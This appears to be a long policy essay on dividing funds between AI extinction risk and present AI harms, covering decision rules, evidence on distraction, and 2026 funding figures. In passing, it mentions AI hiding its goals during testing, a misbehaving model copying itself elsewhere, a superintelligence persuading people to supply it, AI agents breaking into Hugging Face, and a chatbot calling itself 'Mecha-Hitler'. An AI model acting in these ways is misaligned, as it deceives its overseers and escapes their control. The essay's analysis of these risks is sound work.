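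The scoring can also mislead funders, because averaging logarithmic scores undervalues the causes that people are most unsure about, such as loss of control. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* describes how funders often score each factor on a logarithmic scale and add the scores, although the value of a cause depends on the product of the factors. Suppose each extra point multiplies the value by ten, and a cause is equally likely to deserve a score of 0 or 4. Its average score is 2, which stands for a value of 100, but its average value is about 5,000.

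Another error favours those causes. *Expected value estimates you can take somewhat literally* warns that the highest estimates are likely to shrink most on a closer look. Suppose ten causes are equally good, and the estimates have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of half the true value. The funder will pick the cause with the highest estimate, which will on average be 77% too high.

Funders can correct for this by trusting rough estimates less. Suppose the value of programmes follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst estimates that an AI programme is worth 10. If the standard error of that estimate is 1, the funder should expect a value of about 5.5. If the standard error is 3, the funder should expect only 1.9. But this correction is far too harsh if a few programmes are worth thousands of times the average, and the funder has to guess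 whether any are.

Even a careful calculation can result in nearly all of the budget going to work justified by an opinion that the funder thinks is probably wrong. Suppose a funder sees a 10% chance that work on AI is 1,000 times as important as work on laboratories, and a 90% chance that it is worth nothing. On average, AI work is 100 times as important, so with logarithmic returns it should get 99% of the budget.

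### A budget for each worldview

Open Philanthropy puts significant money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, so that no single one receives the whole budget. In *Worldview Diversification*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The set can include claims about facts, moral values and opinions about how to handle uncertainty.

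Karnofsky began with the case against dividing a budget. He cited GiveWell's estimate that a malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while his own foundation's figures suggested that campaigns against cages could provide the equivalent of a year of hen's life for about one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and none if hens don't matter. The two are very unlikely to do exactly the same good per dollar, so a funder who cares only about the expected total could spend its whole budget on the one it thinks is better.

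Karnofsky's reply depends partly on diminishing returns. He guessed that in a field such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good there and 1 unit anywhere else. Spending everything on the best worldview then yields 10 units, while dividing the budget equally yields 14. Spending everything on the best worldview does more good only if it is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, but he thinks the plausible ones are roughly comparable.

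That argument doesn't require separate budgets. If the ten-for-two guess describes a smooth curve, a funder who maximises the good done would give the best worldview about 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, for a total of 15.7 units.

Karnofsky's other main argument doesn't require comparing amounts of good. He imagines people with irreconcilable values negotiating before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will support everyone's main causes until returns fall sharply. On the ten-for-two guess, the rich person gives up about half of what their own cause could have achieved, and everyone else gains far more than that. Dividing the budget also has practical benefits. A foundation with staff in several fields can expand quickly in one of them if it changes its mind. It can also learn more from its record, because a funder that backs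 only one long shot may never see a success, however sensible its grants.

But the negotiation doesn't settle how much each worldview should get. In 2016 Karnofsky admitted that the foundation had no detailed method for this, and that it mostly funded each cause until returns seemed to fall sharply. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), he proposed dividing capital into "buckets" whose sizes would reflect how credible each worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and "fairness agreements" between worldviews.

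The shares still depend on arbitrary choices, such as how to count worldviews. If a foundation recognises two worldviews, one focused on the present and one on the far future, an equal division gives the far future half the money. If it then splits the present-day worldview into global health, animal welfare and domestic policy, the far future's share falls to a quarter without any new evidence. Weighting each worldview by credence avoids this problem but brings back the disputed probabilities.

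Separate budgets can also miss good trades. Suppose a network that monitors wastewater for new viruses costs $10 million. The managers of a global-health bucket consider it as good as $7 million of their usual grants, and the managers of an extinction bucket value it at $6 million of theirs. Neither group should fund it alone, but if the first pays $5.5 million and the second $4.5 million, each pays less than it thinks the network is worth. Managers who expect dangerous AI within five years might also want to borrow from the global-health bucket now and repay twice as much later. Fixed annual shares would prevent that unless the foundation arranged such loans.

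### Guarding against the worst case

A funder who trusts none of the probabilities could ignore them and follow the *maximin* rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea how likely the bullet is should choose B.

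Gardiner recommends this rule only for decisions that meet certain conditions. Three come from the philosopher John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond the safe minimum, and the other options could have unacceptable results. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched stories. In 2006 he thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met these conditions. Sunstein says the crops now look like a badly outdated example, as does nuclear power, to which the social theorist Jon Elster had applied similar reasoning.

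AI arguably meets the first and third of these conditions but not the second. Sunstein observes that eliminating its worst-case scenarios would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other serious hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends whatever it takes to rule out even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are 90% likely. A foundation that followed maximin would spend its whole budget on extinction risks but would have no way to choose among them, because extinction is equally bad whether AI or a virus causes it.

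Maximin gives no answer if the precaution could also end in the worst case. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a loss of control, but it might also deprive people of a vaccine they would need to survive an engineered pandemic. Extinction is then the worst case with or without the ban. Sunstein criticised strong precaution for this paralysis in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. To choose, the funder has to judge which route to extinction is more likely, and that requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid.

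Some economists argue that people always assign probabilities to outcomes, because their choices reveal what they believe. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers don't show that the dogs know the odds. But he accepts that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often give a range. They can then check whether a measure is worthwhile across the whole range. A rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of $150 million to $5 billion should go ahead, even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. Likewise, a funder who is sure only that the risk of extinction is between 1% and 5% can back any programme that is the best use of the money at both ends.

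Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and choosing the safer option sacrifices little. In the hardest cases, he says, decision theory can't replace judgement. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when there is a real chance of catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he would accept some excess precaution as a result.

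### Measures that several views support

A funder could also look for measures that are useful whichever side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this for government policy on AI. They expect the two camps to keep disagreeing, and they doubt that a compromise would work, because some defences against one danger make the other worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave many users exposed to the same flaw. Releasing models openly spreads power and helps defenders, but one of those models could be impossible to control.

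They therefore favour *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage from shocks. Most of the policies they list are "no regret" measures that would help under either view, such as early warning systems, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers, transparency rules for developers, and more technical expertise in government. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that companies selling synthetic DNA should screen orders better and that schools, hospitals and power grids need help finding their security flaws. Screening would help stop an attacker whether or not AI had helped to design the virus.

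Narayanan and Kapoor draw their main evidence from the history of computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet and teenagers could bring down major shopping sites, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies improved browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster, and paid outsiders to report them. Freely available programs could find flaws far faster than any person, and they became a standard tool for defenders, who knew their own systems better than attackers did. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and that government help could have eased it.

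They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can have powerful AI. Limiting nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, although uranium is easier to control than software. In their view, rivals can match the best AI models within months. If restrictions gain only a few months, governments should use the time to strengthen defences. The computer-security comparison supports this for ordinary hackers, but it is less informative about an AI that finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

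*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes the main objection, which is that humanity may get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". Resilience requires survivors, so plans to limit the damage are useless against a disaster that kills everyone. The group also doubts that defensive AI would help if the defenders' systems were misaligned, since those systems might aid the attacker. It compares ordinary security measures to a good password, which stops a common criminal but not a national intelligence agency.

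This objection is decisive against recovery plans, but resilience also includes measures that make a disaster less likely. An AI that needed a virus to kill people would have to get the DNA from somewhere, and screening DNA orders would be one more obstacle. How much screening would help depends on how capable the AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to test systems in minor roles before trusting them with important ones, and to shut down any that misbehave. The AI Futures Project replies that companies aren't always so careful, and cites the chatbot that called itself "Mecha-Hitler" after its developer told it to avoid political correctness.

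Despite this disagreement, the AI Futures Project supports many of the same policies, including transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies". *AI is Not Normal Technology* also rejects their view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct. When people with opposite forecasts recommend the same measure, a funder has a good reason to pay for it without first deciding which forecast is right.

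The shared measures differ in what they can do. Incident reports and outside audits would give both camps better evidence. Reports would matter most for near misses that companies might otherwise keep quiet. Better security would make it harder for thieves to steal a powerful model and for a misbehaving model to copy itself elsewhere. Legal liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but that reason weakens as the damage grows beyond what a company can pay. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and that liability may discourage useful inventions.

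A measure that both camps support isn't necessarily the best purchase, however. Suppose $1 million of research into controlling superintelligence does 100 units of good if superintelligence is a real danger and 1 unit if it isn't, while $1 million of protection against online fraud does 1 unit if it is and 100 if it isn't. Splitting $1 million equally between them does 50.5 units in either case. Spending it all on an incident-reporting system would be better than the split if the system did 60 units in either case, but worse if it did 40. Funders who automatically prefer measures with broad support could therefore do less good than they would with a split, whichever camp is right.

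The rule also doesn't help with the policies on which the camps really disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote competition and open models while staying ready to change course. The AI Futures Project would give much more weight to the possibility that AI is the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced. A government deciding whether to allow the release of open models must still judge which camp is more likely to be right.

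### When to spend

All four rules leave open whether to act now or wait for better evidence. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. General Motors could have chosen alcohol over lead fairly cheaply in 1921, but fifty years later an industry of refineries and engines had grown up around leaded petrol.

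Waiting is valuable if the funder will learn something in time to use it. Suppose a programme costs $10 million and prevents $40 million of harm if a danger is real, and the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. Acting now is worth $10 million on average ($20 million of harm prevented, minus the cost). The funder could instead spend $1 million on a year-long study that will settle whether the danger is real, and then fund the programme only if it is. If the danger can't arrive during that year, waiting is worth $14 million on average. If a real danger has a 40% chance of arriving before the study is finished, waiting is worth only $8 million. The two choices are worth the same when that chance is about 27%.

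A funder who expects dangerous AI within a few years should start sooner than one who expects it in fifty, even if both think it equally likely to arrive eventually. The calculation also assumes that the study will produce a clear result. If an AI could hide its goals during testing, as Bostrom feared, another year of tests might take up time and reveal little.

Sunstein points out that American guidance in force until 2023 allowed agencies to defer a decision while they gathered data, with the warning that delay also has costs. An agency that doesn't know enough to decide usually doesn't know enough to calculate those costs either. The AI Futures Project recalls a column by the economist Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth of Covid-19 cases and others trusted the historical rarity of terrible pandemics. By the time everyone could see who was right, the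 cheapest ways to prepare were no longer available. This is only one case, and the group concedes that other alarms, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded.

The two camps disagree about whether to plan now for AI far beyond today's. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be futile, much as people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have planned for electricity. The AI Futures Project answers that problems such as antibiotic resistance would be easier to manage now if people had taken some simple steps decades ago. Both could be right, because a simple early step doesn't require a detailed forecast. Training a few dozen specialists or setting up an incident register is cheap, and either would take years to arrange in an emergency.

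Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct later. A foundation can stop funding a monitoring project after a year, and a government can let a temporary rule expire. A company that offers a model through its own servers can switch it off, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. By that standard, open release is the riskiest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme, and a government that wants to spread access to AI could begin with services that can be withdrawn.

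## Whether concern about extinction crowds out other harms

Critics of the extinction warnings think public attention and legislators' time are limited, just as a foundation's budget is, so talk of extinction draws both away from people whom AI already harms. If the critics are right, the warnings can hurt these people even when nobody spends money on preventing extinction.

### The claim

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the fullest case that concern about extinction crowds out other harms in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They published the essay in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, issued a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". They reason that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. They expect the neglected problems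 to include privacy, biased decision-making systems, AI's effects on workers, climate change and pandemics. They still support funding some research on existential risk. Andrew Ng made a narrower version of the same claim in September 2026, when he complained that talk of existential risk could distract from practical engineering.

Richards and colleagues think that prioritizing extinction risk hurts work on known problems, but not the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with their premise that attention is fixed, because anyone who gives attention to biased software has less left for extinction. The asymmetry makes sense only if solving today's problems also makes extinction less likely, which they believe.

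They also argue that extinction is very unlikely, because AI depends on people for its electricity and chips, and people could intervene at many points before the whole economy ran without them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that the later of these points would help, since a superintelligence might talk people into giving it what it needed. The distraction claim is that harms already happening would get more attention, money or regulation if people worried less about extinction. This is a claim about cause and effect, and it could be true or false however likely extinction is.

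The two claims do interact when a funder makes a decision. In the opening example, choosing Programme A, which aims to prevent extinction, meant giving up all of Programme B, so A was worthwhile only if the probability of extinction was above about 0.06%. If each dollar spent on A instead took only ten cents from B, and the other ninety cents would have done no good elsewhere, choosing A would lose 500 expected lives rather than 5,000, and A would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.006%. A funder therefore needs to know how much displacement there is, not just whether there is any.

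### What happens to readers

The best test so far is a set of three survey experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

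Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, ratings of those harms should have been lower than in the control group.

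| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

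A P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would probably look true by chance. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only the rise in Study 1 counts as a clear effect, and it goes against the distraction claim.

After reading about extinction, participants in Study 2 thought immediate harms would matter less, but the result just missed statistical significance. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a slight rise instead. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with its data. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be chance and would be small even if real.

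These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't stop people worrying about bias. But the critics are mostly concerned with limited resources, and a participant can rate every harm at 10 without giving anything up. Participants also read the headlines only once, whereas the public has had years of coverage. And the experimenters chose the headlines, while in real life an editor decides whether a story about extinction replaces one about a faulty benefits system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

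### What happens to institutions

In 2023 Erich Grunewald looked for real-world evidence that concern about extinction was crowding out other AI harms in the months after extinction became front-page news. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, organisations working on those harms were still receiving grants, and policy-makers had not forgotten the harms. These indicators cover only the first months of the debate, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

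Even in more recent data, attention to both extinction risk and present harms could grow while one held the other back, because ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything to do with AI. Suppose grants for work on present harms rose from $100 million to $120 million during a wave of extinction warnings. Without the warnings, they might have risen to $140 million or only to $110 million, and we can't tell which from the increase alone.

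Concern about extinction had not taken over the AI safety research surveyed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025). The review covered 383 papers, found by searching two academic databases in November 2023 and following up references from influential papers. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a model fail in ordinary use. Others covered attacks that fool a model with altered inputs, and ways to monitor what a model is doing. However, the search terms included words such as "robust", which bring in a lot of ordinary engineering. The review also mostly excluded work without peer review, including discussions on the online forums where many people who worry about extinction publish.

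Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Grunewald measured how a parliament divides its hearings, or how a foundation chooses between two applicants when it can fund only one. A researcher could compare foundations that took up extinction risk with similar ones that did not, and check whether the first group cut its other AI grants. Researchers could also use hearing transcripts to check whether legislators who spent more time on extinction spent less on discrimination or fraud. Until someone does this work, it remains uncertain whether concern about extinction decreases or increases the attention institutions give to other harms.

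### The premises behind the argument

Critics usually assert the distraction claim in interviews and opinion pieces without setting out how it is supposed to work. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the reasoning. On their account, it begins with the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation.
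3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The remaining premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

Funding for generative AI did grow, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 total. They think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction, and for 2023 that is surely right. Over a longer period, the warnings may have contributed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) says that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. But more money for building AI doesn't have to mean less for people who study its harms, and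 some of the investment may end up paying for their work.

Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, and they did so by playing dangers down. Executives' influence more likely comes from money. Swoboda and colleagues also question whether companies use fear of extinction to divert attention from present harms, noting that Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. In the same year, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company using fear as a diversion would have little reason to silence people who wanted to talk about danger. These are only two examples, though, and a company can fix an embarrassing fault while still preferring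 to discuss the distant future with legislators.

The evidence on politicians is better but also selective. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in 2025, covered bias, fraud and job losses. Newsom and Biden both acted on present harms while the risk of extinction was in the news, but these examples don't show what they would have done without that coverage.

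Even if all four effects were real, present harms would get less attention and money only if the total supply of each were fixed, and Swoboda and colleagues deny that it always is. A warning about extinction can strengthen the case for regulating AI now, and some of that regulation will help with ordinary harms. They concede some trade-offs. Removing bias and abuse from training data is a priority on one view of the danger and may be useless on another, and a law that took effect only when AI reached some future ability would not regulate today's systems. Richards and colleagues give a more mundane example. If researchers have to fill in a questionnaire about how their work affects existential risk, they may put less thought into whether their results can be reproduced or their models are biased.

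Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Their conclusion fairly judges the evidence that critics have offered, but it is a weaker reason to believe that concern about extinction doesn't crowd out attention to other harms.

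### Which warnings break through

In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor complained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that Coxon's resignation, with its prediction of human extinction, drew orders of magnitude more public attention than the attacks by AI agents that came to light over the summer. The attacks led to only "a smattering of headlines". They believe people like Coxon are sincere, but think the warnings are wrong and "counterproductive to AI safety".

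Narayanan and Kapoor don't count the coverage, but few people who followed the news that autumn would dispute the general pattern. Crowding out may not be the cause, though. The attack on Hugging Face became public nearly two months before Coxon resigned, so coverage of his resignation can't explain why editors had shown little interest over the summer. That coverage may even have brought the attack more attention. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the dispute that followed his resignation, also covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

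Narayanan and Kapoor's own explanation for the weak reaction to the attacks doesn't depend on extinction either. They say that hacks are in the news every day and that this one did no known harm to ordinary people. They also distinguish concern from *salience*, or how highly people rank an issue when they have to choose. Many Americans say they are concerned about AI when asked, but in Gallup's polls only about half a percent name AI or advancing computer technology as the country's most important problem. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of these people are thinking of something ordinary, such as a data centre near their home. Because AI's salience is so low, extinction warnings can draw very little public attention away from other AI harms.

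Their account of pandemics supports the same conclusion. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for one or two dollars per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor blame voters, who reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation. Governments neglected this familiar danger long before extinction from AI became a popular subject, so less talk of extinction would probably not be enough to make them prepare.

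Warnings could still damage safety policy by provoking a backlash. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that if people come to see AI safety as a campaign to prevent extinction, those who find extinction implausible will resist safety measures in general. Some reactions in September fit this concern. Asianet Newsable reports that the investor Steve Eisman accused AI companies of trying to "manufacture a crisis" to bring in regulation that would protect them from competitors, and that Trump called concerns about AI "a hoax". But much of the opposition is older than the September warnings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed fears of AI in a widely read 2023 post, and Texas Public Radio reports that he and others founded a political fund to support pro-AI candidates and campaign against people who want regulation. They might well have fought a modest law on incident reporting even if no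 one had mentioned extinction.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long taken the risk of extinction seriously, rejects the theory that companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from near-term harms such as plagiarism and water use. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites the latest AI Impacts survey, whose median estimate of the risk was 10%, and notes that most of the 1,580 researchers who answered were academics without company ties. In the same survey, 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

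This is a good answer to people who allege a plot, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't allege one, and a sincere warning can have the same side effects as a cynical one. Their argument needs a different reply, such as evidence that extinction warnings lead to useful policy. There is a little evidence that they influence the policy debate. Texas Public Radio credits Coxon with helping to prompt Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other chief executives to call for slower development, though the two camps also disagree about whether a slowdown would be useful.

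### Existential risk from ordinary harms

The distraction claim assumes that extinction and present harms are separate subjects, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She describes the usual picture as *decisive* risk, in which a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In *accumulative* risk, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had earlier argued that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

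Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Its main steps are:

1. Convincing fakes become so common that people stop trusting news, records and even messages from friends.
2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments fail to provide enough support for the people who lost them.
3. Criminals take over insecure household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks.
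4. An AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents.
5. Financial markets crash, and riots break out.
6. Governments can't coordinate a response because people don't believe what they are told and each country is busy with its own crisis.
7. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation doesn't recover.

No AI system in this story is superintelligent or power-seeking. The early steps are larger versions of events that have already happened, such as the December 2015 attack in which hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. If Kasirzadeh is right, harms with precedents are part of existential risk, and a funder who pays for more secure power grids reduces both.

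The state of society could greatly affect existential risk. Suppose an attack that blacks out several continents has a 2% chance of happening each year. If a healthy society has a one in 1,000 chance of never recovering from it, the risk of permanent collapse is 0.002% a year, or about 0.2% over a century. If distrust and unemployment raise the chance of never recovering to one in 50, the risk becomes twenty times as high, at 0.04% a year or about 4% over a century, even though attacks are no more frequent. A cost-benefit study that counted only the direct harm from fakes and job losses would miss this added risk.

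The difficult step in Kasirzadeh's argument is the last one, from a worldwide crisis to a permanent one. She acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that today's world is much more connected, citing Covid-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. Covid shows that a shock can become global, but most economies were growing again within about a year, and connections between countries helped to spread vaccines as well as the virus. In Ukraine, engineers restored the power within hours. Her argument makes a worldwide crisis more plausible, but doesn't give much reason to think it would be permanent.

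Another objection is that accumulative risk can include almost anything. Nearly every social problem weakens society a little, so nearly every charity could claim to be preventing an existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor, who find the concept useful, apply it to chatbots that reduce the number of visitors to news sites. Leaded petrol did serious harm by lowering the intelligence of a great many children, and although society survived, a loose enough definition would make it an existential risk too.

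Kasirzadeh says that not every social harm has existential implications, but she leaves it to other researchers to set a threshold. She also accepts that her model may seem too complex for making predictions, but answers that the complexity is realistic and that better monitoring and simulations could make it manageable. Until they do, a funder can ask anyone who calls a social harm existential to name the shock, explain how the harm makes recovery from it less likely, and estimate by how much. Power grid failures would do fairly well on this test because few steps separate them from wider disorder. The decline in visits to news sites would do worse, though it may deserve attention for other reasons.

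Calling ordinary harms existential also doesn't create more money. A foundation that accepted Kasirzadeh's whole argument would still have to divide its budget between research on controlling superintelligence and, say, protection against fraud, but it would compare their effects on the same risk.

### Shared measures and real conflicts

Kasirzadeh thinks decisive and accumulative risks need different institutions. For decisive risk, she suggests central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans, roughly as governments try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Accumulative risk would need many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system. A government could have both, although they would compete for some of the same specialists.

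Some measures serve both camps, in addition to the transparency and incident-reporting rules that Narayanan and Kapoor support along with the AI Futures Project. Richards and colleagues expect everyone to agree that autonomous AI should stay out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They also support research on detecting AI systems that manipulate people, which would help against fraud today and against a deceptive superintelligence later. Kasirzadeh gives interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, as another example. Researchers first wanted interpretable models largely to address social harms, and now use related methods to look for signs of more dangerous behaviour.

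The claim that concern about extinction distracts from other harms matters very little for measures that address both. It matters more when the two camps want different laws from the same busy legislature. A parliament that spends the spring on superintelligence may not reach a bill on automated hiring until the autumn, even if no member opposes the bill.

People with different views of AI risk disagree about whether to pause AI development. Those who fear a loss of control want time to solve problems that they may get only one chance to solve. Those who expect AI to develop like earlier technologies think a pause would delay its benefits and do little for safety. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one", according to Asianet Newsable, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks competition and liability already give companies enough reason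 to be careful. People who care mainly about present harms object that a pause in training stronger models would do nothing about the biased or insecure systems already in use. It would, however, give workers and regulators more time to adapt to the next ones.

The camps also disagree over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Richards and colleagues accept that restricting the release of these models makes sense if the aim is to prevent an AI from spreading beyond human control. But outsiders can inspect open models for bias, and small companies can build on them without depending on a few large suppliers, so restricting them could make it harder to enforce transparency or prevent monopolies. Regulators could require companies to let independent auditors examine closed models, which would address much of the concern about transparency, but the large suppliers would still control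 who can use the models and at what price.

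## How funders and governments divide the money now

Private donors expected to spend about $1.8 billion on reducing catastrophic risk from AI in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. That total is the sum of the estimates, often best guesses, in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a list of grantmakers on the Effective Altruism Forum. Spending to reduce present social harms is harder to add up because much of it is part of the budgets of regulators that do many other things.

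### Catastrophic AI risk

More than half of the $1.8 billion comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

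A commitment often covers several years. The foundation's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has to last three years, and its $70 million or more for Redwood Research has to last two. Researchers will therefore probably spend much less than $1 billion of the foundation's money in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

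The total for a single year also depends on which grants it includes. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its 2025 grants for technical AI safety alone at $157 million. The forum's bulletin gives about $400 million for the same year, the sum of public grants from two of the foundation's funds.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $34.3 million in grants, but recipients will get $9.7 million of that only if they raise matching donations. The fund planned $20 million to $40 million in grants for 2026, including new rounds for climate change and animal welfare.

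The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is far richer than either. Its tax filing valued its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the next year for medical research, jobs, communities and "AI resilience" in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. A few months later Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. By December the foundation had approved $1 billion across all its programmes and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*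 (2026).

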